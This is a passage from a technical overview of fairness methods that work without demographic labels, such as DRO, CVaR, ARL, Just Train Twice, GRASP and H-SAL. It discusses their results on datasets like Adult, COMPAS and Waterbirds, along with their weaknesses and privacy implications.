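People may stop using a service that fails them. If the developer then retrains the model on the remaining users, the group has even less influence on it. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with a simple rule:

next round's users from a group = current users × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. In one simulation, two groups started at the same size, each gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group. One decision rule was accurate for both groups, and standard training found it at first. Then chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the retrained model favoured the larger group, and the difference in size grew. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With distributionally robust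 optimization (DRO), it stayed at about 80%.

The researchers also tested text autocomplete with people. They trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in what they call African-American English and Standard-American English, using five mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% African-American English. For each mixture they built one predictor with standard training and one with DRO, which gave ten systems. They recruited 1,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system again. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect.

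The researchers fed these answers into the model of users staying and leaving. DRO raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority dialect. The result is encouraging but indirect, because the participants typed a dialect that the researchers had assigned to them and the departures were simulated. Participants' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that the training loss did not measure.

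### Averaging the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, gives a simpler version of the same protection. CVaR at α is the average of the worst α share of losses. A group that makes up a share α of the population cannot have a higher average loss than this, so CVaR is also a ceiling on the group's average loss. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that this ceiling is never higher than the chi-squared ceiling.

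Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Two are about members of a minority and have losses of 2.0 and 1.6. One majority example has the wrong outcome recorded and a loss of 1.8, and the other seven have losses of 0.2 each. The minority's share of the examples is 0.2, so CVaR averages the two largest losses, and the necessary chi-squared radius is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4.

| | Loss | Weight in standard training | Weight in CVaR | Weight in chi-squared DRO |
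|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority example | 2.0 | 10% | 50% | 62.2% |
| Mislabelled majority example | 1.8 | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Minority example | 1.6 | 10% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Seven other majority examples | 0.2 each | 10% each | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average loss | | 0.68 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The minority's average loss is 1.8, so both upper bounds hold and are close to it. But CVaR puts half its weight on the mislabelled example and none on the second minority example. Chi-squared DRO does somewhat better. But with the paper's radius of 16, it would put all the weight on the first example, because putting all the weight on one example out of ten gives a distance of only 9.

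The weights also change during training. As the model learns to predict the minority examples, their losses fall, and so do their weights. The loss on the mislabelled example cannot fall unless the model learns the wrong answer, so the example keeps its weight.

### Learning where the errors are

A mislabelled example usually stands alone, whereas members of a badly served group often have something in common, such as a postcode. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* uses this difference. The method, ARL for short, increases the weight of an example only if a second model can predict from the person's data that the loss will be high. It works as follows:

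1. The learner, a small neural network, predicts each person's outcome from the features.
2. The adversary, a simpler model, receives the features and the recorded outcome, and gives each person *i* a score *f*ᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The scores determine the weights. With *n* people in the data, person *i* has the weight λᵢ = 1 + *n* × *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ).
4. The learner adjusts itself to reduce the weighted loss, the adversary adjusts its scores to increase it, and the two take turns until training ends.

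The 1 in the formula gives every example a weight of at least 1, and the weights always average 2. Suppose that the two minority examples in the table share a postcode and an outcome, and that the adversary scores them 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. Each minority example then has a weight of about 4.5 and each other example about 1.4. The mislabelled example has 7% of the total weight, against 50% under CVaR. The adversary has to be kept simple for this to work, because a more flexible one could learn to single out the mislabelled example. In the experiments, a linear adversary worked best.

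"Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning" tests its method, ARL, on three datasets, using race and sex only to score the results. Adult contains 40,701 census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. LSAC covers 27,479 law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. COMPAS covers 7,215 defendants, and the task is to predict who is rearrested within two years.

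The researchers measured performance separately for each group by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the positive outcome higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They chose settings by overall AUC, which a lender without group labels could also do. The DRO figures come from the better of the two versions they tried.

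| | Standard training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, lowest AUC of any group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, lowest AUC of any group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, lowest AUC of any group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

ARL beats DRO in every row, but its advantage over standard training is mostly small. The one large gain is 6.7 points for the smallest group in Adult, where DRO gains 5.8. On COMPAS the worst-off group does slightly worse under ARL than under standard training.

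The researchers' explanation is that ARL helps only groups the adversary can find. They predicted race from the features and outcomes correctly for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in LSAC, but only 61% in COMPAS. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about nine in ten of the Black and White people in Adult are White, so guessing "White" every time would also be right about 90% of the time.

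### Wrong labels

Several teams have found that DRO does badly on COMPAS, where the recorded outcomes are unreliable, partly because an arrest is not the same as an offence. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), ordinary DRO made more errors than standard training on almost all of seven demographic splits.

Zhai and colleagues traced the problem to outliers. On COMPAS, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than standard training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples that were hardest for a standard model, about a fifth of the data, both methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, standard training lost little accuracy, but both DRO methods became less accurate and unstable again.

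ARL resists random label errors better than DRO, but not completely. When its developers flipped labels in the Adult dataset, with DRO set to protect groups of at least 20%, the two methods performed about equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply. ARL declined too, because it cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label. Systematic errors are probably worse for ARL than random ones. If police make arrests more readily in one neighbourhood, the wrong labels there share a postcode, and the adversary can find them as easily as it finds a badly served group. The learner would then give the most weight to the labels that most misrepresent the people living there. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified, has the same weakness.

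Zhai and colleagues propose a fix called DORO, which discards the small share of examples with the highest losses in each training batch before applying DRO. It raised worst-group accuracy on COMPAS from 68.2% to 69.1% for CVaR and from 67.3% to 69.2% for chi-squared DRO, compared with 68.8% for standard training. But the researchers used group labels to choose the best models, and said that how to choose without them is a large open question. Discarding high-loss examples can also remove the wrong ones. In the ten-example table, dropping the example with the highest loss would remove a genuine minority example and leave the mislabelled one.

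Another fix, used in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, is to define possible groups by their features alone, so that a wrong label alone can't place someone in the worst-off group. *LiLAW* (2025) learns example weights meant to cope with wrong labels, and reports fairer results across sex, race and age on the Adult dataset.

### Harm that does not show up as high loss

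A low worst-case loss does not imply parity between groups. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every case correctly has a demographic parity gap. Its loss is zero for everyone, so DRO and ARL have no loss left to reduce. AUC can also miss gaps between groups, because adding the same amount to every score in one group would get more of its members approved without changing the AUC of either group.

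Methods that aim for parity can leave the worst-off group no better off. The developers of ARL compared it with MinDiff, which uses group labels to reduce differences in false-positive rates. MinDiff kept the difference between the sexes to between 2 and 5 points, but its lowest group AUC on the Adult dataset was 0.835, lower than with standard training. Wang and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that focusing on the worst case does not necessarily improve parity, although some experiments have found that it reduces the equalized odds gap.

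Training can also equalize a model's performance across groups by making it worse for everyone. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) examines models that estimate the probability that an online comment is toxic. Under standard training, these probabilities were less reliable for comments mentioning some identities, such as "black" or "white". Group DRO, which used group labels, removed this difference only by making the probabilities unreliable for all comments. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, rose from 0.010 to 0.118 on the background comments used for comparison.

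The training loss does not measure some harms. If an employer's past hiring decisions were biased against women, a model trained on them has a low loss on women when it copies the bias. A lender's training data also omits its wrongful refusals, because refused applicants have no loan to repay, and reweighting the data cannot recover the missing cases.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The worst-off set it finds may differ from the groups known to have suffered discrimination, and the method does not enforce fairness towards any particular group. It suits speech recognition much better, because there the harm is the error itself.

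### Newer methods and the cost to everyone else

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) return to the problem of the oversized ball in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They consider a model that may be used on a different mix of groups after deployment, and they measure distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of chi-squared. If a group makes up 20% of the training data and its share in use could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the ball needs a radius of 1.15. A ball of that size also contains the worst 32% of the data, whoever they are, along with changes to features and outcomes that are unrelated to the mix of groups. They conclude that the ceiling is then not very informative about the change that matters. Their own method considers only changes in the groups' shares, which makes its guarantee much tighter, but it needs group labels in training.

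SURE, one of the successors to ARL that Wang and colleagues describe, searches without demographic labels for a region of the data where the error rate is high enough to be statistically significant. It then gives extra weight to everyone in that region, including people whom the model already classifies correctly. If it finds no such region, it does not change the weights. This should reduce the influence of chance errors, but SURE cannot guarantee fairness for a specific demographic group.

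The other concern is the loss to people outside the worst-off group. On CelebA's hair-colour task, Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Blind Pareto Fairness, also in the survey, is designed to avoid needless losses. It protects the worst-off of all groups that are large enough, and rules out any model if another would do better for every group.

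Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, divide people into groups by their features and train a separate model for each group. They aim for each model to be at least as accurate for its own group as a single shared model or any other group's model would be. On five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, dividing people into two groups gave an overall accuracy 0.6 to 3.5 points higher than a single model's.

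The comparison favours the new method, which uses a neural network to assign people to groups, while the single model is a plain logistic regression. Some of the gain may come from this added flexibility. Cai and colleagues also did not test their method against DRO or ARL. Because the method forms its own groups, a lender's model could meet both of the method's conditions and still be less accurate for Black borrowers than for White ones.

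## Inferring substitute groups from errors, clusters and text

Some methods guess which training examples belong to a neglected group, then train the model as if the guess were a group label. A lender with no record of applicants' race could then use debiasing methods that normally require one. The guess can come from the model's own errors, from clusters in the data, or from other signals, such as a labelled dataset from elsewhere or what people write about themselves. The lender always has to assume that the guess is related to the protected attribute, which it cannot check without some group labels.

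### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, build their guess from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. List every training example that this model misclassifies. This list is the error set.
3. Make a new dataset in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a fresh model on the new dataset in the standard way.

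The early stop matters because a large neural network can eventually memorise its training data, which would leave the error set empty.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example knew how all 200 applicants would have behaved. Its model misclassifies 16 of the 100 applicants from group A and 34 of the 100 from group B, so B makes up 68% of the error set. If λ is 5, B's share of the training data rises from 50% to 59%.

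Liu and colleagues used four datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies one of the answers. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the contradictions often contain words such as "not". In CivilComments, it must recognise toxic comments, which mention certain demographic groups unusually often. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

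| | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice improves worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training. It closes an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy is 4.2 points below the best method's on each dataset. All these results depend on tuning with group labels in the validation set.

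The error set is a poor way to identify the worst group. On Waterbirds, the set included 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up just 2.2% of the set. The method still helps because the worst group is 2 to 16 times as common in the error set as in the training data. Which examples from each group are in the set hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

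Some of the gain may have little to do with finding groups. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA training data but, judging by the paper's figures, about 86% of the error set, and most of them are women. Copying the error set therefore also balances the two answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the answers alone does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so a developer should try that first.

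Just Train Twice, like CVaR, concentrates on high-loss examples, but it selects them only once. On Waterbirds, CVaR's high-loss set sometimes contained as little as 20% of the worst group, because the set kept changing as the model learned. When the researchers updated Just Train Twice's set of misclassified examples after every ten passes through the data, the method's worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1%.

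The method is simple and works with almost any classifier. It assumes that a partly trained model makes most of its mistakes on the neglected group. This assumption fails if the mistakes are mainly mislabeled examples or are spread evenly. A developer can roughly check this without group labels by testing whether a simple model can predict from the features which examples are in the error set. If it can't, the errors are probably scattered, and copying the misclassified examples is unlikely to help any group in particular. Predictable errors do have a pattern, but it may have nothing to do with a protected attribute.

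### Detecting bias during training

Learning from Failure, a 2020 method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains two models side by side, the first of which is meant to learn the misleading pattern. The first model's loss on each example is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct answer and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence by *p*^*q*. If *q* is 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence, and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 32%. This shifts the first model's training toward easy examples.

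Each example's weight in training the second model is the first model's loss on it divided by the sum of both models' losses. If the first model's loss is 2.0 and the second's is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.5, it is 0.17. These weights change throughout training, which Liu and colleagues, who developed Just Train Twice, say generally makes training less stable. In their comparison, Learning from Failure did worse than Just Train Twice on all four datasets.

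*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) also looks for bias while the model trains, but uses the model's internal representations. It attaches a small classifier, called a bias detector, to every layer of a language model. Each detector receives that layer's representation of a text, without the correct answer, and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. MABR flags a text when a detector confidently predicts success, which it takes as a sign that the main model is relying on a simple clue. It also flags every text that the main model gets wrong. Other classifiers are then trained to distinguish flagged texts from unflagged ones, while the main model is trained to adjust its representations to make this harder.

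Yin and colleagues tested MABR on judging the sentiment of tweets in African American English and mainstream US English, and on predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. The table gives results for BERT, a widely used language model. The gap is the typical difference in true-positive rate between dialects for the tweets, and between women and men for the biographies.

| | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
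|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.1% | 24.3 points | 86.9% | 13.5 points |
| Just Train Twice | 76.2% | 19.1 points | 84.9% | 13.2 points |
| R-LACE (uses group labels) | 73.9% | 14.0 points | 86.8% | 13.3 points |
| MABR | 76.6% | 13.7 points | 85.7% | 10.1 points |

MABR's detectors and its training against them both contribute to its results. On the tweets, combining the error set from Just Train Twice with MABR's training gave a gap of 17.3 points, and combining MABR's detectors with copying gave a gap of 16.8. Yin and colleagues also used no group labels to decide how long to train. They continued as long as accuracy stayed above 98% of its peak.

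MABR is based on the assumption that simple clues are unfair. This is doubtful for sentiment, where a word such as "delighted" makes a tweet easy to classify because it expresses the sentiment being classified. The evidence that the detectors find shortcuts is also weak. Before the debiasing stage, every detector predicted whether BERT would classify a tweet correctly with more than 79% accuracy, but BERT was right about 77% of the time, so always predicting success would have worked nearly as well. If MABR removes useful clues, the developer will see accuracy fall, but accuracy does not show whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

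### Clusters as stand-in groups

If the members of a group resemble one another, an algorithm that sorts records by similarity may separate them from everyone else. Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data, without using the sex column, in *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation* (2023). They trained a neural network to compress each record into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that preserves the relationships between the columns. They sorted the embeddings into two clusters and used each person's cluster number in place of sex in two debiasing methods that need group labels.

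Without debiasing, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 20 points. The Fair Mixup method reduced it to 10 points with the true labels and to between 7 and 16 with cluster labels, depending on the network and the clustering algorithm. Adversarial debiasing reduced it to 19 points with the true labels and to between 5 and 16 with cluster labels. This isn't strong evidence that clusters can replace labels, because the true labels barely helped adversarial debiasing. A developer without group labels also couldn't tell which of the six combinations of network and clustering algorithm had worked.

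Chaudhari and colleagues checked the clusters by training one linear classifier to predict the cluster and another to predict sex. The two classifiers' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.25. They call this high, but it corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, where 0 would mean the same direction and 90 would mean no relation. The Adult dataset is also an easy case, because one of its other columns distinguishes husbands from wives. In a lender's data, the two clusters might separate homeowners from renters, or older applicants from younger ones.

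Ordinary clustering ignores how well the model serves each person. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, cluster the gradients instead. An example's gradient shows how the model's settings would have to change to fit that example better. For logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a probability, it is

gradient = (predicted probability − actual outcome) × features

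A borrower's gradient is the prediction error (the predicted probability minus the outcome) multiplied by the borrower's features, with the error itself added as one more entry. For a borrower who repaid, the outcome is 1. If the model predicted 0.95, the multiplier is −0.05 and the gradient is close to zero. If it predicted 0.10, the multiplier is −0.90 and the gradient is almost as large as the features themselves. Well-predicted borrowers therefore cluster near zero, while badly predicted ones stay spread out according to their features. Badly predicted borrowers who share a postcode and an occupation form a separate cluster, and a borrower whose outcome was recorded wrongly usually falls outside any cluster.

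GRASP uses an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers. It discards the outliers and uses the clusters as group labels for group DRO. Discarding outliers is its main advantage over Just Train Twice, which copies wrongly labelled examples along with neglected ones.

Zeng and colleagues scored the guessed groups on a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect match gets 1. GRASP scored 0.75 on Waterbirds, 0.55 on COMPAS and 0.26 on CivilComments. The same algorithm applied to the image features scored 0.04 on Waterbirds.

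More accurate inferred groups did not reliably produce better models. On Waterbirds, GRASP raised worst-group accuracy from 60.8% to 68.5%. George, an older method that clusters features together with losses, reached 75.2%, although its groups scored only 0.28. Group DRO with the true labels reached 86.7%. On COMPAS, with twelve groups defined by race, sex and outcome, GRASP raised worst-group accuracy from 47.1% to 47.4%. The paper also reports a large gain on CivilComments, but its GRASP and George figures for that dataset match those for a deliberately corrupted version of Waterbirds to four decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

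GRASP assumes that each neglected group needs a different correction to the model. Because it places people whose outcomes the model predicts well close together, it cannot separate groups among them, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Like DRO and ARL, it therefore cannot reduce a parity gap that remains when the predictions are correct.

### Groups that each get their own model

Cai and colleagues want fairness without making any group worse off. They object that equalising error rates can mean lowering accuracy, which is hard to defend in medicine. Their method forms groups and trains a separate model for each, requiring that no group would do better with a single shared model or with another group's model.

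A neural network assigns people to groups and is trained together with a separate model for each group. In early experiments it put most people in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes. The penalty makes it harder for a small minority to get its own model.

The researchers compared this with dividing people by a protected attribute. When they split COMPAS defendants by race, 78.6% got a model that did at least as well in their own case as any other available model. With the learned groups, the figure was 85.7%. One learned group contained a much larger share of non-white men under 45, and the other a larger share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. When the researchers imitated this split by hand, using race, sex and age, the figure was 81.4%. This supports their argument that race alone can be too crude a division.

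Both requirements apply to the learned groups, however, so a protected group can still be worse off. Suppose one learned group contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. The single model is correct for 75 of the A members and 8 of the B members, or 83% overall. The learned group's own model is correct for 81 and 4, or 85% overall. The method's own measures would show only this improvement, even though accuracy for the B members has fallen from 80% to 40%.

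### Transfer from a labelled population

Group labels may exist somewhere else. Islam, Chen and Cai, in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing*, a 2024 paper from the payments company Visa, suggest that a bank could use public mortgage records, which include demographic data, to help debias a fraud detector trained on records that don't. The method has three stages:

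1. Two neural networks convert the labelled and the unlabelled records into the same kind of embedding. Training makes the two sets of embeddings correlate, pairing people who had a favourable outcome in one dataset with people who had one in the other.
2. A group estimator learns to predict the protected attribute from the labelled embeddings. It then estimates the attribute for the unlabelled people. The method treats the more confident half of these estimates as true and uses them to improve the rest.
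3. The final model learns its task while an adversary tries to work out each person's estimated group from the model's predictions. The model has to make accurate predictions that give the adversary as little help as possible.

Unlike error-based methods, this one lets the developer choose the attribute. It also directly targets the demographic parity gap. Islam and colleagues tested it with sex as the attribute on two income datasets and one credit-card default dataset. They also tested a version with group labels for 1% of the training examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes.

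| | Standard training | Transfer | Transfer with 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: gap | 16.4 points | 7.8 points | 10.3 points |
| Adult: balanced accuracy | 77.3% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| ACSIncome: gap | 12.3 points | 9.6 points | 8.3 points |
| ACSIncome: balanced accuracy | 79.8% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Card defaults: gap | 11.4 points | 8.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Card defaults: balanced accuracy | 78.1% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

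By contrast, ARL widened the gap on all three datasets, to 17.5 points on card defaults. This is further evidence that methods designed to help whoever has the highest loss may not improve parity.

The method assumes that the attribute is related to the other features in similar ways in both populations. The favourable results come from fairly easy cases. Adult and ACSIncome are two versions of the same income-prediction task, and the card-default data included an artificial column that the researchers designed to correlate with both sex and the outcome. When they transferred estimates of race from Adult to COMPAS, the gap fell only from 23.5 to 22.1 points.

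Some failures are visible without group labels. If results vary widely between runs, the estimates are probably unreliable. Across ten runs on card defaults, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy was 9.2 points for the transfer method, against 1.0 with 1% of the labels. The small labelled sample also restored most of the lost accuracy, so an organisation that can survey even a few hundred people has good reason to do so.

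### Confidence and visible traits

Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, looked for a signal in the model's confidence. They trained a simple model on COMPAS without race and grouped its predictions by confidence. The largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 13 points for predictions below 60% confidence, while the differences were 35 to 37 points for those above 80%. Among the predictions above 80%, the model missed 39% of reoffenders in the group the researchers call privileged and 2% in the other.

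Ni and colleagues suspect that the model has confidently learned the bias in the recorded outcomes. But the same pattern can appear when every recorded outcome is correct. Suppose a model's risk estimates are exactly right and its confident predictions cover 350 people from each of two groups. In group A, 300 people have a 10% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 90% risk. In group B, the numbers are reversed. The model predicts reoffending only for people with a 90% risk, so it misses 30 of A's 75 reoffenders, or 40%, and 5 of B's 275, or about 2%.

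Ni and colleagues' method, Reckoner, splits the training data at 60% prediction confidence and trains one neural network on each part. The low-confidence network then trains briefly on the high-confidence network's predictions and passes what it has learned back to that network, which also learns from the recorded outcomes. Reckoner adds adjustable noise to the data so that the networks use only the most informative features. They report that it beat earlier methods on COMPAS and on a newer version of Adult, considering both accuracy and fairness. The approach depends on uncertain predictions being fairer than confident ones. On the newer Adult data, this held for people with high incomes, but the error gap for people with lower incomes was small even among confident predictions.

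Majumdar and colleagues use visible traits that are not protected. To debias a classifier that predicts whether a face is labelled attractive, their method, NPAD, measures how much the classifier's accuracy varies with each of the other labelled traits, such as a big nose. It selects the trait with the largest difference, then adds others that are statistically independent of those already chosen, to improve the chance that one of them correlates with sex or age. Two traits and the attractiveness label define eight types of face. NPAD trains the network to separate these types clearly before training it to predict attractiveness.

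The researchers report a significant reduction in bias across sex and age groups. Their argument is strongest when a chosen trait matches the protected attribute exactly, and they concede that a developer without the attribute cannot confirm this. CelebA makes a match likely, because its 40 labelled traits include beards and lipstick. Few organisations have photographs labelled in this much detail. If the selected traits are unrelated to sex and age, accuracy will become more even across groups defined by traits such as nose shape, without necessarily changing for women or older people.

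### Erasing what self-descriptions reveal

Shao and colleagues avoid assigning anyone to a group. Their method, H-SAL, takes its signal from the "About me" text on Stack Exchange profiles, where people mention their jobs, qualifications and languages. The task is to predict whether users will rate an answer as helpful. A language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers **x**, and the writer's profile into another list **h**. H-SAL then works as follows:

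1. Average the products **xh**ᵀ over all examples. The resulting matrix **Ω** records how strongly each feature of the posts varies with each feature of the profiles.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the *k* directions in which posts vary most with profiles. These form the columns of **U**.
3. Replace each **x** with (**I** − **UU**ᵀ)**x**, which removes those directions and keeps the rest.
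4. Train a simple classifier on what is left.

It builds on SAL, which does the same with a group label in place of **h**, so the comparison below tests whether profiles can replace labels. The gap is the typical difference in true-positive rate between groups, in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

| | No erasure | Random directions | SAL (uses labels) | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
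| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

H-SAL matches or beats SAL in many cases, and a single erasure covers several attributes. But H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only the few that each label defines. This difference may explain part of H-SAL's advantage and why it usually lost more accuracy, up to 3.9 points. Some of its clearest successes concern reputation on the site, which no discrimination law protects.

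The results for gender are weak. On Super User, H-SAL did only slightly better than removing 50 random directions. Shao and colleagues attribute the weak results to small initial gaps. That explanation fits Stack Overflow but not Super User, where the gender gap was larger than the gap for any other attribute. Another possible reason is that the gender labels were guessed from names.

H-SAL assumes that the part of the protected attribute that shows in people's posts also shows in their profiles. Shao and colleagues give a counterexample in which posts reflect both profile and attribute but the two are unrelated to each other. Erasing the profile information then leaves the attribute untouched. They also prove a limited guarantee. If posts correlate with profiles at *a*, profiles correlate with the attribute at *b*, and both correlations run along the same direction, then under some technical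 conditions the correlation between posts and the attribute is at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

or zero if that is negative. With *a* and *b* both at 0.8, the minimum is 0.28. At 0.7 it is zero, so even fairly strong correlations may not guarantee that the profile leads to the attribute.

People who say little about themselves pose a further problem. Shao and colleagues excluded posts whose writers had too little or no profile text. H-SAL can still erase from those posts the directions it learned from other writers, but if the posts contain different signals of their writers' group, the method has had no chance to learn those signals.

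### Whether an inferred group is itself sensitive data

An organisation that uses these methods to avoid holding sensitive data may end up creating it. This is hard to avoid, because a guess helps a particular group only to the extent that it matches who belongs to that group, and a closer match reveals more about those people. Guessing also takes away people's choice to withhold the information. An applicant who declines to state their ethnicity may never learn that a model has estimated it, and so cannot correct the estimate.

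The objection is strongest against transfer from a labelled population, which produces an explicit estimate of each person's protected attribute. If the attribute is ethnicity, the estimate is special-category data in the EU, just like a guess from a surname. To address the privacy risk, Islam and colleagues propose encrypting the estimates during training and discarding the estimator afterwards, because the finished model doesn't need it.

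An unnamed cluster is harder to classify. The label "Cluster 2" doesn't reveal ethnicity, but anyone who knows the ethnicity of a few dozen members could work out whether the cluster is mostly one group. An error set reveals much less about individuals. In the lending example, knowing that someone is in the error set raises the chance that they belong to group B from 50% to 68%. On CelebA, only about one in ten people in the error set belongs to the worst-off group. Reckoner records only how confident a model was, although Ni and colleagues found that the ages and past records of Black and White defendants differed most where the model was confident.

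H-SAL never estimates anyone's group, but it may use sensitive text, such as a profile that states a person's religion or illness. The GDPR's exception for data that people have clearly made public might cover an open profile but not a job applicant's private covering letter. Shao and colleagues warn that others could misuse such methods to profile people or infer private attributes.

Deleting the inferred groups after training removes much of the risk, and Just Train Twice, MABR and GRASP all allow this. The method of Cai and colleagues does not, because it must assign every new applicant to a group before choosing a model. On COMPAS, those groups partly followed race, sex and age. An American lender that discovered such a pattern and kept using the method could be accused of deliberately using a proxy, which the National Consumer Law Center considers unlawful even under the CFPB's 2026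 rule.

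## Tuning a method when no labels are available

Just Train Twice trains both of its models without group labels, but a developer still has to decide when to stop training the first model, how many times to copy the examples it misclassifies, and how long to train the second. Liu and colleagues made these decisions using a group-labelled validation set, which a lender without labels doesn't have. If the settings are badly chosen, the method may do no better for the worst-off group than standard training.

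### Why the settings matter

Training of the first model has to stop before the model memorises the training data, but if it stops too early, the model makes mistakes of every kind. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model was trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower outside that range. The number of copies also matters, because with one copy the method is the same as standard training, and with very many the second model learns the copied examples at the expense of the rest.

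The second model's stopping point can matter even more. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), Roburin, Corbière and colleagues reran Just Train Twice without stopping early. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 56.0%, compared with the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported for a model stopped after about three passes through the training data.

Standard training is also sensitive to its settings. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%.

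Average accuracy hardly reflects such differences, because the neglected group is so small. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 19,867 photographs show blond men. The best version of Just Train Twice had an average accuracy 7.6 points below that of standard training on this dataset, so a developer who tuned for the average would have rejected it.

### The same methods tuned with and without labels

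Liu and colleagues tested this directly on two of their four datasets. They tuned three methods once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy, then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
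| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

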